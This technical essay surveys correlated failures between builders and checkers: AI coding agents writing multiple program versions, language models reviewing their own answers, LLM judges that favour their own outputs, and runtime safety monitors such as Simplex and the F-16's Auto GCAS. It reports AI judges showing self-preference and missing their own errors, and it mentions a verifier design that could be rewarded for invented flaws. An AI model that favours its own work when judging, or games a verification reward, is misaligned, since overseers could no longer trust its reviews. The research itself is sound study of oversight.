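Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder produces a flaw on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. Suppose that, for any particular case, the checker's luck has nothing to do with the builder's. The chance that a flaw gets past both is then *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). Averaged over the cases that the system meets in use, this gives

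*P*(escape) = E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E means the average. The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is by definition E[*bt*] − E[*b*]E[*t*], so the second step only rearranges the terms. But it separates what engineers calculate when they multiply two failure rates from what they leave out.

The covariance cannot be negative if the cases that are harder for the builder are always at least as hard for the checker. For two cases *x* and *y* picked at random, the differences *b*(*x*) − *b*(*y*) and *t*(*x*) − *t*(*y*) have the same sign, or at least one is zero, so their product is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance. If the builder and checker have exactly the same strengths and weaknesses, the covariance equals the variance of *b*, which is zero only when every case is equally hard.

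Suppose that the delivery company's server reviews the robot's footage every night, and that one pedestrian in ten carries an umbrella. The detector and the server both find umbrellas difficult:

| Pedestrian | Share of encounters | Detector misses (*b*) | Server misses (*t*) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With umbrella | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Without umbrella | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
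| Average | | 5.9% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

Multiplying the two averages predicts that both will miss 0.7 percent of pedestrians. They actually miss 4.0 percent, about 5.5 times as many, and nearly all of these people are under umbrellas.

A server that missed 12.5 percent of pedestrians in every kind of weather would let through only 0.7 percent. Even one that missed 20 percent in all weather would let through just 1.2 percent, though it would look worse when tested alone. A company that chose its checker by average accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one. Adding more checkers of the same type doesn't help much. If a second server had the same weaknesses as the first but otherwise made its mistakes independently, 3.2 percent of pedestrians would still be missed by all three programs.

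The covariance can also be negative, so in principle a well-chosen pair can fail together less often than an independent pair. A server that missed only 5 percent of people with umbrellas and about 13 percent of the others would have the same average, but the pair would let through less than 0.4 percent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods and showed that this diversity can make simultaneous failures less likely.

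### Measuring a pair

The formula implies that independence is a property of a pair of components in a particular setting. The server is a poor check on the robot's detector in a rainy city, but might be a good one in a desert, or for a detector with different weaknesses. Ghanem proposes measuring independence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else has planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the umbrella example, the server misses 69 percent of the people whom the detector missed and 12.5 percent of people in general, so the ratio is 5.5.

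The result depends heavily on which cases the engineers plant the flaws in. If they tested the server only on people without umbrellas, its miss rate would be 5 percent and the ratio would be almost 14. With only umbrella carriers, the miss rate would be 80 percent and the ratio 0.9, which would make a badly matched pair look slightly better than independent. The planted flaws therefore need to cover the same mix of cases as in actual use, which engineers may not know. Ghanem, who has not run the measurement himself, recommends calculating a separate ratio for each class of fault and measuring again whenever either component changes.

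### The experiment repeated with AI agents

AI coding agents have made it cheap to produce several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the specification that Knight and Leveson's students had used. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 random tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

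More than half of the programs never failed, but the failures of the others overlapped. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. That estimate is inflated, because one program failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, fewer than three shared failures were expected, but there were 419.

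Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which may be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), for example, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different languages, and many pairs of these programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

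Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and Ghanem repeats this, but the original analysis only partly supports it. A question about whether points fit inside a circle is hard to answer correctly, but its meaning is clear. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity about how to compare angles, but it affected two other conditions.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote.

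| Per million inputs | Programs by students (Knight and Leveson) | Programs by AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Mean failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

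The two experiments drew their inputs differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, voting cut the students' failures about seventeenfold and the agents' only threefold. The agents' improvement is also less general than a reader might infer from the average, because the one poor program accounted for more than half of all individual failures and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs made it. About a third of the groups failed on at least one input, and those groups failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, which is fair for someone who cannot tell in advance which programs are good.

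### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification may have unusual traps, so a broader test is valuable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models attempted each problem in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, writing five programs for each combination. The researchers discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed three basic tests.

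They compared the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average if their failures are independent. For example, two programs that fail four and five of ten tests should share two failures on average. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than predicted. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, the figure was 72 percent. Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder for every program, which the prediction ignores. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, and shared failures harm users whatever their cause.

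Voting by five programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, the share fell to 24 percent. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. For the model pair whose failures overlapped least, voting by five achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement. But no combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The best pair, which included GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

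Programs that fail in different ways can also share a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them contained the same mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. On a small set of tests, such programs could look more independent than they are.

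The researchers argue that contest problems are a favourable case because they are short and precise and have one correct answer, so results on real software are unlikely to be better. This prediction is plausible but untested. The researchers left out the largest models available, partly because of cost.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

As models improve, their mistakes should become rarer, but the remaining ones might also become more alike. Goel and colleagues reported this trend in 2025 in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Two models with unrelated errors will both be right or both be wrong on 52 percent of questions if each is 60 percent accurate, and on 82 percent if each is 90 percent accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore used a measure of agreement on mistakes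 that corrects for chance. According to Ghanem's account of their results, errors became more correlated across many pairs of models as capability rose, and a model acting as a judge favoured models that resembled it.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite among their twelve models. The stronger ones had less in common with the others, apparently because they avoided the simple errors that weak models shared. Programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together. The two results may be compatible, since one study compared answers to questions, the other compared programs that had failed tests, and they used different models and measures. But given both results, it is unsafe to assume that the next generation of models will be better or worse at checking each other.

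All these studies also compare systems that do the same job. None directly measures how often a model reviewing code misses flaws introduced by the model that wrote it. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models from one source fail together as builders, defenders and testers. The hypothesis may prove too pessimistic for checkers that use a different method from the program they check, as Freivalds' test does.

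### What diversity buys

The experiments support using different models instead of several copies of one. But a different brand name is weak evidence that a model is different. Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Companies train their models on overlapping public data, and some build on the same base model. Ghanem expects a larger benefit from tools that don't learn from examples. A memory sanitiser, for example, reports when a running program uses memory it should not. It does not rely on what code usually looks like, but it covers only the faults its designers built it to detect.

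The value of diversity also depends on what the system does when its parts disagree. A voter has to produce an answer, so it fails when a majority is wrong. Some systems can stop instead. Swedish State Railways ran two different programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. The flap control on the Airbus A310 disconnected if its programs disagreed, since the aircraft could land safely without it. Such a system fails dangerously only when both programs give the same wrong answer. The delivery robot could stop whenever its camera and an ultrasonic sensor disagreed about an obstacle, but if they disagreed often, it would be stopped for much of the day.

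These gains concern the factual question and errors in carrying out a specification, not errors in the specification itself. The experiments could not have detected specification errors because, in each one, a reference program or its output defined the right answer. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had helped to correct. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems because each allowed more than one valid output.

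The escape formula also applies when the specification is wrong. Suppose that following the specification causes harm in 2 percent of cases. A builder that follows it perfectly will cause harm in all of those cases, and a checker that applies it perfectly will pass them all, so *b* and *t* both equal 1 there. The escape rate will be at least 2 percent however many such checkers the engineers add. For example, three robots from three manufacturers that all keep 5 metres from a pedestrian, as specified, would block the same wheelchair on a narrow pavement, and all three would vote that this was correct.

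Engineers can diversify the specification too. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that produced two independent formal specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. In another project, by Kelly and Avizienis, the specifications were in three different languages, but one person wrote them all, so the same misunderstanding could appear in each. Comparing specifications can expose disagreements between their authors, which the people entitled to decide the system's purpose must then settle. It can't expose an error the authors share, such as the same wrong distance.

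## Experiments on language models reviewing their own answers

Freivalds' test and the sorting validator check an answer by a different method from the one that produced it. When a language model reviews its own answer, the same program, with the same training, both writes and checks it. The approach is popular anyway because it needs only another prompt. Early experiments found that it helped little. The results are partly different for later models, which are trained to work through problems at length.

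### How the experiments work

In the simplest experiments, researchers give a model a problem, ask it to review its answer, and then ask it to answer again. Other experiments add outside feedback, such as an answer key or a program that checks each solution. Comparing the two results shows how much the feedback contributed. To test whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in its own answer, researchers can plant the same error once there and once in a user's message. They can also have a model choose between its own answer and another model's, then compare its choices with people's opinions or an answer key.

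Accuracy can rise after a review because the model has learned to find errors, because the extra computation allowed a second attempt that might have succeeded without any checking, or because a tool, a test or a person supplied information the model lacked. Only the first would show that the model can review itself. A fair experiment therefore gives the model no outside information and compares the review with another use of the same computation.

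### Revision without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested several models of that period on question sets including GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). They let each model review its answers up to twice. In a separate run, they used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as the model had the right answer.

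| Percentage correct | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2, everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

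Earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used the answer key in this way. Using the key prevents the model from changing right answers, and on multiple-choice questions it also rules out wrong options. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to about 88 percent in two rounds. Most of the rise to 89.7 percent could therefore come from elimination.

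Without the answer key, the models lost accuracy by abandoning right answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, lost only half a percentage point on each test after two reviews with the best of three review prompts, a difference of one question out of 200 that could easily be chance.

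The same researchers also tested whether criticism improves accuracy more than extra computation does. In a method called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7 percent of the GSM8K problems with a single answer and 83.0 percent with nine responses produced through debate. A simple majority vote among nine separate answers, with no debate, did better, at 88.2 percent.

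### Puzzles and plans with a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems that a short program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its terms disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback either from itself or from a sound checker, one that never gives a wrong verdict.

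| Percentage solved | Single answer | Self-review | Checker reports only right or wrong | Checker identifies first error | 15 separate tries, checker picks | 15 separate tries, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

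Self-review made the results worse in three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, this was because GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings among the 500 proposed. Its verdicts were right 72.4 percent of the time, while a program that rejected every colouring would have been right 76.4 percent of the time. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

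Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 judged plans better there, rejecting only about 15 percent of correct ones, and reviewing its own work raised its score from 40 to 55 percent, though the sound checker still did better.

More computation helped only when something could pick out the right answer. Majority voting over 15 tries achieved almost nothing, although it had worked well on GSM8K. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and in the Game of 24 GPT-4 was right on only one try in twenty. With a sound checker, one correct try is enough. Even so, GPT-4 solved only 42 percent of the Game of 24 problems with 25 tries. If the tries had been independent and the puzzles equally hard, it would have solved about 72 percent. The most likely explanation is that it failed on some puzzles nearly every time.

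Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little and that the gains came mostly from many guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 was able to use the content of the feedback. It scored 87 percent when the checker identified the first error, compared with 60 percent when the checker reported only whether the answer was correct and 68 percent with 15 tries and no feedback.

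### What reasoning models changed

The models in these two studies usually stuck to one line of reasoning. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out long workings and often review them before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) helps to explain the difference.

Tsui asked whether a model leaves an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because nothing triggers the correction. The test uses three sets of problems with wrong solutions: 286 trivial tasks, 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted mistakes, and 448 problems with mistakes that models had made. Each mistake appears either in the user's message, which the model replies to, or in the model's own answer, which it continues. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own answer.

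Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) ÷ (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error, but 28 percent of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. For reasoning models, it was close to zero and sometimes negative.

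Tsui traces the difference to training. The typical ordinary training example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 of them. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Nearly all the examples came from outside mathematics, while most of the test problems were mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than new facts.

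Even without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent, almost level with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, although it is a hint that something may be wrong.

These results show less about everyday self-review than the percentages suggest. Every problem in the three sets contains an error, so a habit of reconsidering can only help. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the harm came from models revising right answers, and this test has no right answers to revise. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. Even then, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, although they had the knowledge to catch these errors.

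### Review by the same model, a relative or a stranger

If a model misses most of its own errors, another model might catch them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine tests. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Llama 3), and those of unrelated models.

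The researchers measured how much each pairing would improve accuracy if one model, the solver, kept trying until the other, the verifier, accepted an answer. With enough tries, accuracy approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of the answers it accepts that are right. The *verifier gain* is this precision minus the solver's original accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Its precision is therefore 82 percent, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the verifier instead accepted 80 percent of wrong answers, it would accept 32 of them, and its precision would fall to 63 percent, a gain of only 3 points.

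Models gained the least from reviewing their own answers, somewhat more from review by a related model, and the most from review by an unrelated one. The models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When one model checked another's answers, it accepted more wrong ones if the two models' solutions were more alike. This fits the finding that programs with similar weaknesses fail together.

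Two of the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-review. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already correct what they can while solving the problem, which leaves little for a separate review to fix. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases do not prove that a real check took place, but the suggestion is a plausible partial explanation and agrees with Tsui's results.

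The comparison is not entirely even, because a strong model has less to gain from checking its own answers than a weaker, unrelated model has to gain from being checked by it. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points. A strong model's wrong answers also tend to come from problems it finds hard, where its judgement is likely to be poor as well. Its leniency towards those answers may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a preference for its own work. The risk to someone who relies on the review is the same in either case, but hiding which model wrote the answer could help only if the cause is a preference.

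Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, although Lu and colleagues contrast that task with Sudoku and describe it as having no such shortcut. The models' results on matrices may therefore reflect their method of checking more than the limits of the task.

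### Whether models favour their own work

Companies also use language models to grade other models, and these graders may be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote each.

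The rates at which two models chose their own summaries added up to more than 100 percent, the total expected if both judged purely on quality and agreed. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models that did so more accurately also preferred their own summaries more strongly. But swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25 percent of cases and Llama 2's in 89 percent, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

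In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-ran this study and three others with a control missing from the originals. A judge model that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is better. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own.

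The control removed most of the effect, leaving only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, chose its own wrong answer 52.8 percent of the time on a broad test of knowledge, only 10.3 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones, but this result is based on fewer than 200 summaries in each case, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior. Some larger models kept a clear bias. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 percentage points on the test of knowledge.

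Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three showed no measurable bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses three leading models as graders, found no strong pattern in a side check. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found self-preference in every model and signs that related models favour each other. Labels may matter as well as content, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate identical output more favourably when it is attributed to them.

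Greater ability does not reliably remove the problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in two reasoning models. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the larger models were better judges overall but worse at spotting their own mistakes. One strong model judged that it beat the others 73 percent of the time, but the true figure was 66 percent. Difficult questions may also explain part of this. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment with three models, the effect vanished for two and fell from 35.3 to 6.5 points for the third.

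### Training a model to check its own proofs

A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so checking the conclusion against an answer key does not show whether the proof is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to rate the proof as correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained a model to assess its own proofs more accurately.

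Training began with mathematicians scoring a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematician's score and *s*′ was the verifier's.

A verifier could get this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it invented the flaw. The mathematicians therefore also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train another model to judge whether a reported flaw is real.

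Finally, they trained a proof-writing model to follow each proof with an assessment of it. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score)

where the assessment score depends on both the accuracy of the model's self-rating and the quality of its criticism. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting an error, and gains more by fixing it.

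The trained model improved its proofs by reviewing them. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average scores rose as the researchers allowed more rounds of revision, up to eight attempts. For each problem they also ran 32 separate series of attempts. The proof that the model rated highest scored well above the average of the 32, which suggests that the model can judge proofs, since it could not pick out a better one just by making more attempts. However, the scores in this test came from the researchers' own verifier, which shared much of its training with the model, so both may have missed the same flaws.

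The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each one 64 times, and revising for up to 16 rounds. The scores do not show how much of the success came from this computation and how much from the model's skill at checking. But the proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

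The model had no help from people or tools during the competition problems, so this counts as self-review, although people had supplied the standard of rigour during training. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced the mathematicians' scores, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. It is not known how long this process could continue before the labels drifted away from what mathematicians accept.

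### Who holds the answer key

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers can tell whether an answer is right. GSM8K comes with solutions, Sudoku has fixed rules, and mathematicians can grade a proof. The researchers need a standard like this to distinguish a good review from a bad one, but it means the experiments measure verification rather than validation.

Judging news summaries comes closer to validation, since a good summary is one that serves its readers. But Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge in place of readers, after adjusting its instructions using a small sample of human judgements. Their result depends on how well that sample represents what readers need.

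An earlier study had reported that self-review raised a model's score from 44 to 67 percent on a task that required writing text with a given list of concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the review prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put fuller instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent on its first attempt, and a review then lowered the score to 75.1 percent. The earlier researchers had supplied the missing instructions in the review prompt, so the model had not discovered on its own that its instructions were incomplete.

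None of the experiments described here deliberately gives a model a faulty task to see whether it reports the fault. Such a test would be easy to build for a contradictory task. Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 the smallest number of colours that would work for each network. They could instead have allowed one colour fewer and counted how often GPT-4 reported that the task was impossible. A model could detect this fault from the task alone, by reasoning about the network.

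Tests are harder to design when the task is consistent but wrong. For example, it may be possible to plan a route that keeps the delivery robot 5 metres from every pedestrian. A model might usefully ask whether wheelchair users can get past, and researchers could count how often it does. But to judge whether the question is relevant, they would need to know what the people on that pavement need. If they relied on their own opinion, the test would measure how well the model predicts the researchers' views, which may be wrong.

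## Prototypes of monitors that keep a machine within certified limits

The experiments on language models needed researchers who already had the right answers. A vehicle on the move has no known right answers to check against, but its makers can set limits, such as a minimum altitude or a stopping distance, and a small program can check those limits many times a second. Such a program is a *runtime monitor*, which observes a system in operation and can warn, block an action or take over. Usually, a complex controller proposes each action, a simple and verified monitor checks it, and a safe fallback takes over if the action would break a limit.

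Engineers like this pattern because testing or proving a whole system takes so much work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Any change to the code would invalidate the evidence. Verifying the operating-system core seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took 25 to 30 person-years. A monitor may have fewer than 100 lines, so verifying it should take much less work.

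### A complex controller and a simple substitute

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a system with two controllers. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, this *Simplex architecture* lets a system keep the safety of one controller and gain the features of the other. The high-performance controller normally controls the system, and it may be a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers build the simpler high-assurance controller by conservative methods. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

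Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because the system must switch before the machine breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. Designers of a Simplex system therefore define a *recovery region*, which contains only the states from which the high-assurance controller can still keep the machine within its limits, and the system switches at the region's boundary.

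Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and must stay at least 5 metres from a person who is standing still. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop. If the person is *d* metres away, the recovery region contains every state in which

*h* = *d* − 5 − *v*²/2 ≥ 0

At 2 metres per second, the robot has to start braking 7 metres away. While it brakes, *d* and *v*²/2 both fall at a rate of *v*, so *h* stays constant. A robot that starts braking with *h* at or above zero will therefore never come closer than 5 metres. This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it holds even if that controller commands the robot to drive into the person.

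In practice the switch has to come a little earlier, because the monitor checks at intervals. If it checks every half-second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre between checks. A function like *h* is also hard to find for more complicated machines. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that the simple controller keeps the machine safe, to identify the recovery region. Other systems repeatedly simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the machine's current state, rather than calculating the region in advance, and switch while the manoeuvre would still succeed.

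Hobbs and colleagues use the broader term *run-time assurance* for any system that can replace or modify unverified commands to keep a machine safe, whether the commands come from software or a person. Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the main controller changes, which is useful if that controller learns. Civil aviation rules demand strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and engineers often can't produce it for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues therefore see run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification, though not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers the method's use in aircraft.

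The guarantees apply to a model of the machine. If wet ground halves the robot's braking power, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. It will start braking 7 metres from the person and stop 3 metres away, even though the monitor worked as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) added a component that monitors uncertainty and can also trigger the switch. They show that their version can handle a class of physical failures as well as software failures.

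### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

The best field evidence comes from a monitor on aircraft whose main controller is a human pilot. American F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

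The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the area around the aircraft's current and predicted position. It starts a recovery only at the last instant, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin. It waits this long to avoid false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had already fitted six warning systems to the F-16 without changing its accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and early warnings annoyed other pilots so much that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

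*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This ranking makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that gives too many nuisance warnings, which would leave them unprotected. Engineers have since adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers. Edwards Air Force Base describes these as minor changes that widened the protection and made nuisance warnings less likely.

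AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The pages are undated, so one count may be older. Both counts come from the system's developers, and a full assessment would also need the number of unnecessary recoveries and of crashes the system failed to prevent. Counting saves also takes some judgement. The instructor in one such incident told Air Combat Command that at first he couldn't tell whether the system or his student had righted the aircraft.

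AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, which account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities. The number of saves isn't enough to confirm that percentage, but the 2016 recovery is strong evidence that the system can work when a pilot can't act.

Auto GCAS also has a source of information that is unusually independent of the pilot. A pilot's loss of consciousness has no effect on a GPS receiver, so the monitor is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the person it monitors. But it depends on its map, and an obstacle missing from it could go undetected no matter who was flying.

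### From pilots to learned controllers

A monitor doesn't have to take over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails that blends two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far inside its safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In September 2024, the researchers flew Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and had a human pilot try to break its limits. They report success at all 14 test points over five flights.

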